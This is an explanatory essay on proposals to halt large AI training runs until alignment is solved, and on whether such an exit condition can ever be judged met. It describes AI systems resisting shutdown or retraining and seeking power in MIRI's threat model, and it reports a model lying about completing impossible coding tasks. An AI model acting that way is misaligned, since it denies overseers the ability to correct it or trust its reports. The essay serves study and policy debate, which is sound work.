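# Halting AI Compute Until Friendly AI Is Solved: The Problem of Saying When It Is Solved

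## What is a compute halt that lasts until friendly AI is solved?

A compute halt is a rule that caps or stops the large-scale computing behind advanced artificial intelligence. It may limit the computation a developer can use to train one AI system, or the specialised chips and data centres that do the work. Such proposals usually come from people who fear that an AI far more capable than any human could drive humanity to extinction. Some of these people would keep the halt in force until researchers work out how to make such an AI safe. The older name for that aim is friendly AI, and most researchers now call it alignment.

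### Friendly AI and alignment

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for AI systems that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The definition covers every system able to make such plans, however capable, so he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the machine is weak or misinformed. "Friendly" describes how the system acts, and Yudkowsky did not think programmers would have to copy the human instinct for friendship. To readers who objected that all morality is relative, he answered that nearly everyone would call the extermination of humanity a bad outcome, which gives programmers at least one definite target. He hoped for much more agreement than that, but thought this much was enough to show that "Friendly" means something.

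"Alignment" has a slightly different meaning. Nate Soares's *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017) describes the problem as aligning smarter-than-human AI with its operators' goals. Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit that had published Yudkowsky's text under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. In MIRI's 2025 position statement, *The Problem*, alignment means the technical work of robustly directing superintelligent AIs at intended objectives. An AI could in principle be aligned with its operators but unfriendly to everybody else, if it did exactly what they intended and they intended something terrible. Most writers on AI risk want both properties and use the terms loosely. They disagree about how much researchers would have to achieve before anyone could call the problem solved.

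### Why some people expect a disaster that nobody could reverse

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The usual worry is that such a machine would be indifferent to people and could do enormous harm without hating them. In MIRI's example, a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness might find it easier to rewire human brains, so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars, than to build a world that people would want. Philosophers have failed for centuries to spell out what that goal means, even though it sounds simple when stated in a few words, and a machine would act on whatever its programmers had managed to write down.

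MIRI's fuller argument, in its 2025 statement, begins with the claim that AI progress has no obvious reason to stop at the human level. In three days, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human player. MIRI also argues that an AI that can carry out long and difficult projects must keep steering towards a result when obstacles come up, and that this is all "having a goal" needs to mean. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in that sense, because it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does.

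Developers, however, train a modern AI instead of writing its goals into it line by line. They adjust a neural network, a very large set of interconnected numbers, until its outputs score well, and they have little insight into how the finished network works. They may train for the wrong goal, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment, or they may train for the right goal and get a system that pursues something else, a failure of inner alignment. MIRI's researchers regard inner alignment as the more fundamental problem and compare it with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people with a taste for sugar, which served them well only until junk food became available.

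The last step explains why the disaster might be permanent. A system is less likely to achieve almost any goal if somebody switches it off or retrains it, and more likely to if it has more money, influence and machinery. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal would therefore tend to block attempts to correct it. Engineers normally make a technology reliable by letting it fail and fixing what broke, but that method doesn't work if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to fix anything.

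People disagree sharply about how likely all this is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments take no aggressive action soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable number, and on another occasion put the risk above 50%. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini for a philosophy journal, stresses that the argument from power-seeking holds only under certain assumptions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* breaks the case into the premises that superhuman systems will have goals, that those goals will be bad enough to cause extinction, and that the systems will achieve them. It concludes that each premise has a substantial probability, so the argument depends on quantities and cannot be settled by logic. Someone who puts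 the danger at one in ten, far below MIRI's figure, may still support a halt if it is feasible and its harms are bearable.

### Compute, and why it is the usual thing to restrict

Training an AI system takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which researchers count in floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOPS measures speed, in operations per second.) Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) operations a second would carry out about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days at full speed. A rule can cap that total or restrict the chips.

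*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why controlling compute appeals to regulators. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can keep other people from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time.

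Big AI projects are also hard to hide. Training and running an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and need large supplies of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues note that chips can be counted, and they cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres existed in 2023 in the size class of one Microsoft site in Iowa, the type of site that trained GPT-4.

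The chip supply depends on very few companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for making the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. These figures are several years old and the shares can shift, but new companies face high barriers to entry. The ultraviolet machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

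Compute is still an imperfect means of controlling AI. A government may see a data centre on a satellite image and not know what its owner is running there. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, and some specialised systems with dangerous uses need little compute. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the things that control over compute would make possible, but they do not call for a halt, and they say they disagree about which of these things would be desirable.

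Another reason to look at compute comes from Yudkowsky, who argued in 2001 that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI, because brute force can substitute for insight. He saw no obvious way for it to make building a friendly AI easier, since friendliness depends on understanding. Better chips therefore reduce the skill needed to build some AI, but not the skill needed to work out a theory of friendliness. He thought that with enough hardware, people might even create an AI by accident.

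Yudkowsky concluded from this that friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first became feasible, before the gap widened. The same reasoning seems to support stopping the growth of hardware, but he did not believe that anyone could stop the chip industry. He suggested that those who thought otherwise should first try ridding the planet of nuclear weapons.

### Slowing the chip factories

A decade later, the independent writer Gwern took the possibility more seriously in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012). Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. Gwern wrote about whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail to run it. He cites estimates that this would require between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴³ operations per second. Nobody will have that much computing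 power unless Moore's law continues, which depends on ever more advanced factories that mass-produce cheap processors. These factories are few, very expensive and within governments' reach, so governments could delay brain emulation by regulating them.

Much of the essay gives evidence that the factories are a weak point. Fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's chipmaking. Twenty manufacturers could make one old generation of chips, and only five could make the newest. TSMC expected to pay more than $26 billion for a single plant, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. In December 2010 a voltage drop cut power at a Toshiba memory-chip plant for 0.07 seconds, and one analyst estimated that world shipments of that kind of memory could fall by 7.5% over the next two months or so. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit factories that made a quarter of the world's hard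 drives, and Gwern estimated from later prices that the floods had set back progress in cheap storage by two years.

One objection is that regulation would scatter the industry into small or secret workshops, as it has with illegal drugs. Gwern replied that a drug cook can work in a bathroom, whereas a chip factory may use 60 megawatts of power and relies on its size to keep prices low. If production did move to small workshops, chips would cost more and progress would slow, as the regulator intended.

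He was much less sure that anyone should try. Slower computing means slower economic growth, and he pointed out that poverty kills. He also thought China very unlikely to join. The essay examines whether such a policy could work but does not settle whether it would be a good idea.

Unlike the halts now under discussion, Gwern's proposal was aimed at brain emulation, and by his own reasoning slower hardware would make it more likely that AI written from scratch came first. It also set no condition for ending, because its only aim was delay. One of his footnotes mentions a closer precedent, a "moratorium on producing faster computers" that the computer scientist Anthony Berglas had proposed to deprive AI of computing power. Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

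In those years, people who worried about AI had their own reason to neglect hardware. The Singularity Institute's staff wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that they suspected AI was mainly a software problem, which faster chips would not solve. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) that hardware matters even on that view. If the right algorithms arrive only after decades of growth in computing, there will already be a huge stock of cheap hardware to run them, and copies of a human-level AI could soon outnumber people. They called this a computing overhang. Since then, developers of large language models have found that general performance improves predictably with more compute, which ties AI progress to hardware much more closely than the institute had supposed.

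In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace complained that people who feared extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing down. She wanted them to consider options such as cutting the compute available for AI and halting some categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, which she said might mean forever for some systems. By March 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for a shutdown in TIME, and he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. MIRI now wants a global moratorium on superintelligence "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary."

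### The four pieces of a conditional halt

"For as long as necessary" leaves a good deal open. A complete proposal would need the elements in this invented rule: *no training run above X FLOP until body J finds that S*, where S is the claim that researchers have solved alignment.

X, the maximum number of operations allowed in a run, is part of the restriction. The restriction could instead limit chip production or the size of data centres. The drafters have to decide details such as whether two half-sized runs count as one, and they may have to lower X as algorithms improve, but an inspector can still compare the number of operations in a run with X.

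S is the exit condition, meaning whatever must be true or done before the halt ends. S could be a date, which would require no investigation, but the S in the invented rule requires someone to find out whether it has been met. A success test is an exit condition that requires that researchers have solved alignment and includes a way to find out whether they have.

J is the judge, which might be a panel of scientists, a regulator, a court or a vote among the states that signed a treaty. Yudkowsky had little faith in any of them in 2001. He doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI if obeyed and also let a court verify that it had been obeyed.

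The fourth piece is the default, which determines what happens while J is undecided. It is easy to overlook because the invented rule only implies it. The rule "no run until J finds that S" keeps the halt in place if J does nothing, whereas "no run for five years, unless J renews the ban" lets it expire. After thirty years without a decision from J, runs would still be banned under the first rule but allowed under the second, even if both rules had the same limit, judge and question. Medicine has a real example of a long-lasting default. By Grace's account, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

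Few proposals contain all four pieces. Gwern's essay has only a restriction. Grace's third option adds an exit condition, strong confidence in safety, but doesn't specify whose confidence counts. MIRI's one-line demand makes the default clear but has no exit condition or judge. The bills and draft agreements of 2025 and 2026 fill these gaps in different ways.

A halt that waits on friendly AI is difficult because the rule works only if J can recognise that S has come true, and nobody has yet said exactly what S is.

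## When would the halts now proposed end?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the best-known call for a halt, an open letter to AI labs. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). The signatories asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but set no maximum. If the labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, whose length they did not specify. A voluntary pause would also have left each lab to decide when to start again.

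By October 2025 the institute had replaced the fixed time limit with two conditions. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" both are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". Senator Bernie Sanders copied the statement's wording into the findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, but the bill's own conditions for ending the moratorium are quite different.

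"Not lifted before" would allow governments to keep the ban even after both conditions were met. Roussel and colleagues give the wording as "until", which suggests that the ban would end at that point. More importantly, the statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether a consensus exists. Suppose that 80% of alignment specialists thought a company could now build superintelligence safely, but only half of all machine-learning researchers agreed. Supporters and opponents of lifting the ban could both cite the statement.

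Public buy-in is easier to measure, because pollsters already ask about it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the statement doesn't specify which country's public matters or how large a majority counts as "strong". It also applies to superintelligence rather than computing, so it sets no compute limit for an inspector to check.

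### PauseAI's demand for a guarantee

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes something closer to a complete rule. It would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 but allow narrow systems, such as programs that read medical images. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. The group wants every UN member state to sign a treaty adopting this rule, but it also urges individual countries, above all the United States, to begin at once.

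The judge would be a new international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need its approval to start training runs above a certain size (PauseAI suggests a billion parameters), and again to release each system. The agency would also hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

PauseAI describes the exit condition in two ways that are not equivalent. Its headline demand is for a pause "until we know how to build them safely" and keep them under democratic control. It also says that a training run above the limit should be allowed only if somebody can guarantee the system's safety. A research field needs to learn how to build safe systems only once, but the agency would have to decide afresh for every large run whether that particular system's safety was guaranteed. The group warns against relying entirely on tests of a model's abilities,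 but does not say what a guarantee would consist of.

It does address the possibility that alignment has no solution, and in that case it would never allow the training. Because a run needs approval, the training would stay blocked as long as alignment was unsolved, even if nobody had proved it unsolvable.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed of these proposals is a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it as a practical version of the 2025 statement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty adds a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model).

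The cap is low, at a tenth of PauseAI's. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make the cap enforceable, they would also forbid keeping more than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach the cap.

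The treaty is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open to debate, but they suggest four:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved alignment-related problems for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
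- a cautious AI project under global monitoring

The first two concern alignment, but the others concern who gets to build superintelligence and what people might do with it, so the halt could continue even if researchers solved alignment. Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first. This is one reason they expect the halt to last at least years, and potentially decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They would prefer a treaty that can run for a long time and that leaders can shorten later.

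Only an Executive Council could end the halt; none of the four conditions would end it by itself. The Council's only members at first would be the United States and China. Fundamental changes need an amendment that every Council member agrees to, so either government could keep the halt going alone. MIRI also provides for a review conference every three years, but the ban would stay as it was if the Council's members disagreed after the conference.

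The halt could also end or weaken without any finding about alignment. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, although it would have to cooperate while the others made sure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The treaty's technical body could loosen the halt step by step by raising the FLOP thresholds, unless a Council member vetoed the change. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders might abandon the treaty if they came to fear a secret project elsewhere more than building superintelligence themselves.

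Better algorithms could also weaken the cap over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. For this reason they would restrict research on AI algorithms, though they admit they don't like doing so.

### The data centre moratorium, clause by clause

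Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill restricts buildings and equipment but does not limit the size of a training run. A site counts as an AI data centre if people use it to develop or operate AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. Nobody could start or continue building such a site, or upgrade one. Sites already running could continue to operate, and a developer could still train a bigger model by using more of their chips.

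Section 3(b) sets two conditions for ending the moratorium. Congress must pass one or more laws that "ensure" a long list of things, and those laws must include a provision that expressly ends the moratorium.

Only item (A) on the list is about AI safety. Under it, the federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release to ensure that they are "safe and effective". The products must also pose no threat to "the future of humanity", to civil rights or privacy, or to working families' health and well-being. Building could therefore resume once a review process existed in law, before any product had passed it.

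The bill defines terms for data centres, computing hardware and exports, but not "safe". The drafters of the later law would have to define it or leave that to the reviewing agency. The bill does not mention alignment, and it mentions superintelligence only in the findings, where Sanders quotes other people. Item (A) poses a further problem for someone who supports a halt for MIRI's reasons, because the required review comes before *release*. The law that item (A) requires would not have to cover a dangerous system that a company trained and used only internally.

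Item (B) requires that the economic gains from AI and robotics benefit workers and not only the owners of technology companies. The laws must include policies to prevent AI from displacing people from their jobs, and must ensure that the companies share their wealth with the American people. Item (C) sets five requirements for any data centre that somebody builds or upgrades after the moratorium:

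- It does not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills.
- It does not worsen the threat of climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities it affects can approve or reject it.
- It receives no government subsidy.
- It creates union jobs with strong labour standards.

Most of these conditions have little to do with whether advanced AI is safe, but each is as necessary as item (A). If researchers solved alignment but electricity bills were still expected to rise, the conditions would not be met.

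The bill does not specify who decides whether a law "ensures" all this. In practice Congress would decide, because only Congress can write the provision that ends the moratorium. If it passed every law on the list but left out that provision, the moratorium would continue. And because one Congress cannot bind the next, a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The list is therefore mainly a statement of what the moratorium's supporters want in return for ending it.

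Section 3(c) would require the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on AI data centres, including their water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and cooling chemicals. The reports would not have to cover which models a developer trained at a site or how those models behaved, so they would give Congress very little help in judging safety.

Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the American list. The ban would in effect end separately for each country, once it had such laws. The section does not end the export rule when the domestic moratorium ends.

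### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Six months later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill with a different design. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would place a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with no condition for lifting it, but would only pause work on other advanced AI.

How much the permanent ban covers depends on how superintelligence is defined. Under the summary's definition, a system is superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it is capable of disempowering humanity. Bostrom's definition requires more than matching people, so the permanent ban could cover much less capable systems than his definition does. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would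 pause AI and jail violators*, describes the definition in the bill's text more narrowly, as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

According to Stan, the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Sanders and Casar say these rules, and the accompanying model reviews, are meant to ensure safe and secure development. But the pause would end when these conditions are met, whatever researchers have learned about alignment by then. Its length would depend a good deal on politics. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling them quickly and having the department issue weak rules.

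After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Reviewing plans first would close part of the gap in S. 4214, because officials would learn of a system before anyone trained it. The bill also bans systems with what its sponsors call precursor characteristics of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. These are more specific criteria than "safe", though officials would still have to decide how much deception to allow.

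The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down but not stop. His plan, published on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), includes a waiting period. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, faster and faster.

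The law that Amodei proposes would set a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The waiting period isn't a compute halt, since it limits what a company does with a finished model, not how much computing it uses. But it is a useful comparison because it ends after a fixed number of days.

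*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles from the plan, including the wait of 60 to 90 days. Others would require risk assessments, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. Those evaluators might well find something alarming during the wait, but stopping the company after that would require some other power.

Amodei thinks that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself and would lose money by stopping. His default is to continue development, whereas most of the other proposals would halt it. PauseAI,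 for example, would keep large training runs banned until somebody shows that they are safe.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, and he names the treaty by Scher and colleagues as one candidate.

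### Success tests, procedures and dates

| Proposal | What it restricts | Exit condition | Judge | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Each lab | Labs may resume after six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Nobody named | The ban continues |
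| PauseAI | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4, including any run above 10²⁵ FLOP | People know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | A new international agency | The ban continues |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed from 10²² | Left open; suggestions include a research track record and a consensus on methods | The United States and China, unanimously | The ban continues unless states withdraw |
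| U.S. Senate bill S. 4214 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Laws on AI review, workers and data centres, one of which ends the moratorium | Congress | The moratorium continues |
| Sanders and Casar: the ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | None | None | The ban continues |
| Sanders and Casar: the pause | Developing AI that takes 10²⁵ operations or more to train | A new department has its staff and rules | Nobody named | The pause continues |
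| Amodei | Using a new frontier model to help build the next | 60 to 90 days pass | None needed | The company may go ahead |

The table contains three kinds of exit condition. The 2025 statement and PauseAI's proposal set success tests, which make the end of the halt depend on whether people can build advanced AI safely. Both tests are incomplete. The statement relies on agreement among scientists but doesn't name anyone to determine whether they agree. PauseAI's proposal gives the decision to an agency but doesn't specify what evidence the agency should accept.

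Other halts end when people complete a procedure, such as Congress passing a law that ends the moratorium, or a department hiring its staff and publishing rules. A journalist could check whether either had happened without knowing anything about alignment. Officials then have to judge safety after the halt, when they approve or reject actual AI systems.

The third kind is a date or a period of time. Amodei's waiting period is a clear example. The 2023 letter is a looser one, because "at least six months" sets the earliest restart but not the latest.

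The treaty by Scher and colleagues combines two of these kinds. It suggests success tests among its conditions, but the halt would end through a procedure, a unanimous decision by the Executive Council. The two governments could make that decision because they believed researchers had solved alignment, or because both wanted the economic benefits of more capable AI.

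## Is it circular to end a halt when alignment is solved?

One objection to success tests would remain even if everyone agreed on the compute limit and the judge. It is that nobody could apply such a test without already having much of the solution. For the rule *no training run above X FLOP until body J finds that S*, where S is the claim that researchers have solved alignment, the argument goes like this:

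1. The halt ends only if J recognises that S is true.
2. To recognise S, J needs a definition of "solved", evidence that researchers have met it, and enough trust for other people to accept the finding.
3. Supplying the definition, the evidence and the trust is a large part of solving alignment.
4. So nobody can apply the rule without having done a large part of the work that everyone is supposed to be waiting for.

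### Do the premises hold?

The claim that only J's recognition can end the halt is true of PauseAI's proposal, which bans large runs until an agency approves them. It is less true of rules with other ways out. For example, a state could leave the treaty by Scher and colleagues on a year's notice, and a later Congress could repeal Sanders's moratorium.

The halt ends when J finds that alignment is solved, whether or not that finding is correct. J can therefore keep the halt going after researchers have solved alignment, or end it before they have. The circularity argument is about a halt that never ends, but someone who fears extinction has more reason to worry about one that ends too early.

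The second premise is too strong because it requires a definition, and people can recognise many things they can't define. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mentions the task of telling whether a picture contains a bus, which people judge easily even if they would struggle to specify what makes an answer right. If an aligned superintelligence were as easy to recognise as a bus, J would not need a definition. J needs one mainly because people will disagree, and if an American official says only "I know it when I see it", a Chinese official has no way to check that judgment.

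The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is true of the definition and the evidence but not of the trust. Saying exactly which outcomes are good is much of the original problem of friendly AI, as MIRI's example of the happy people in jars suggests. Anyone who could produce good evidence about which goal a trained network is really pursuing would have made great progress on inner alignment. But trust between governments is a political problem, and two states could keep doubting each other's scientists long after those scientists had solved alignment.

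"A large part" is also a matter of degree. If the definition and the evidence are nine-tenths of the work, J will have a usable test only shortly before researchers finish. If they are one-tenth, J could have the test early and then wait for the rest. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be weaker than it sounds. The halt can begin before the drafters have a definition and evidence, because J doesn't need them until the day it ends. The researchers who claim to have solved alignment could supply the test with the solution. PauseAI's demand for a guarantee before each large run works roughly like this.

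### Circularity, dependence and regress

People who call a rule circular may mean that its terms define each other, that it depends on something nobody has yet, or that anyone who judges whether it has been met must be checked by another judge.

A rule is circular in the strict, logical sense if its condition gets its meaning from the rule itself. Suppose a regulator must allow a training run if and only if it is safe, and the law defines a safe run as one that the regulator allows. Together, these clauses require only that the regulator allow the runs it allows, so it could allow or refuse any run and still follow the law. Sanders's data centre bill could become circular in this way if the reviewing agency defined a "safe" product as one that had passed its review.

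Most proposals for a halt avoid this circularity, because whether an AI kills everyone does not depend on how a treaty defines safety. It is also not circular to make something conditional on solving an unsolved problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and people understood the offer even though nobody had a proof.

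Dependence is a weaker charge than circularity. It means only that the rule needs an input it does not produce. A ban on selling a new drug until trials show it is safe depends on somebody running the trials, and there is nothing illogical about that. But regulators know how to interpret a drug trial before it starts, while alignment researchers still have to produce both the result and an agreed way of interpreting it. The four-step argument supports the charge of dependence, because a success test is useless until someone works out what "solved" means and how to find out, and banning large training runs does not by itself get that work done.

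The regress begins when somebody asks J to justify its test. Suppose J accepts S because an AI system passed a test, T₁. J then needs a reason to believe that systems that pass T₁ are aligned. It might cite a study, T₂, that checked T₁ against other evidence, but then it needs a reason to trust T₂. Ancient Greek sceptics raised a general version of this problem, now called the problem of the criterion. People need a reliable method to sort true beliefs from false ones, but they seem to need some beliefs they already know to be true to find out which methods are reliable.

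This problem would rule out every kind of judgment if it were fatal. In practice, people start from cases they are confident about. Early thermometer makers had no other measure of temperature to check their instruments against, but they could rely on ice always melting at about the same temperature.

Alignment researchers have some fixed points of this sort, though only for failure. Bowkis and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when given impossible coding tasks, lied about having completed them in 29% of samples. Researchers can reject any test of honesty that such a system passes. But they have no superintelligence known to be aligned, so they can't check whether a test would correctly pass one. The regress is therefore a real difficulty for J, but it comes from a lack of known cases and not from the logic of the rule.

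### Finding a solution and recognising one

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how a person can search for something without knowing what it is, and how he would know he had found it. One answer is that a person can know enough about a thing to recognise it without knowing enough to produce it. Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Trying the prime numbers in order, they will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but if they are told the answer, 83 and 97, they can confirm it with a single multiplication.

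This is the most serious reply to the third premise. If recognising a solution to alignment is far easier than finding one, J could have a working test before most of the research was done.

The Riemann hypothesis is a spectacular recent example. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859, and as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. For a number *s* whose real part is greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

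ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Riemann zeta function has a standard extension to every complex number except *s* = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

Computers had found trillions of these zeros, all on the predicted line, but mathematicians did not count this as a proof because the hypothesis covers infinitely many. They knew exactly what was missing, but went 167 years without finding it.

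On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

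The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had checked:

- The hypothesis as written in Mathlib is the right one, which experts had already confirmed.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
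- Every step is valid, according to several proof checkers written in different programming languages.

The last check shows how a regress of judges can stop. Lean had contained a bug that put its reliability in doubt, so a sceptic could reasonably ask who had checked Lean. Two of the programs come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. To object further, a sceptic would have to doubt set theory, which mathematicians were using long before Alpöge began.

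A judge can sometimes recognise a solution well before anyone can explain it. For example, nobody needed to understand the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis to accept it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separately written checker went through almost 1.5 million declarations (the definitions and results behind the theorems) and found no errors. His draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

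The single day is a little misleading, however, because other people had prepared the test in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work of putting the hypothesis into Mathlib. The first formal version did not account for the point *s* = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with prime numbers. Even a problem stated exactly in 1859 needed careful translation before a computer could check a proof of it, though that work was tiny compared with finding the proof.

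### What would the equivalent statement for alignment be?

A statement about one AI system might have this form:

*For every situation e in E, what the system M does in e leads to no outcome in B.*

M is the trained system, E is the set of situations it could meet, and B is the set of unacceptable outcomes. Developers can already describe M exactly, because a neural network is a file of numbers and a program that runs them, but nobody can describe E or B exactly. E would have to include situations that no tester has thought of, and some that the AI itself causes. If B contained only human extinction, a system that kept everybody alive in jars would satisfy the statement.

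S is broader still, since it means that researchers have solved alignment, not just built one safe machine. A statement of S would have to cover every system that a certain training method could produce, including systems far more capable than any that exist. Proving such a statement would bring further difficulties, but J would require the statement first.

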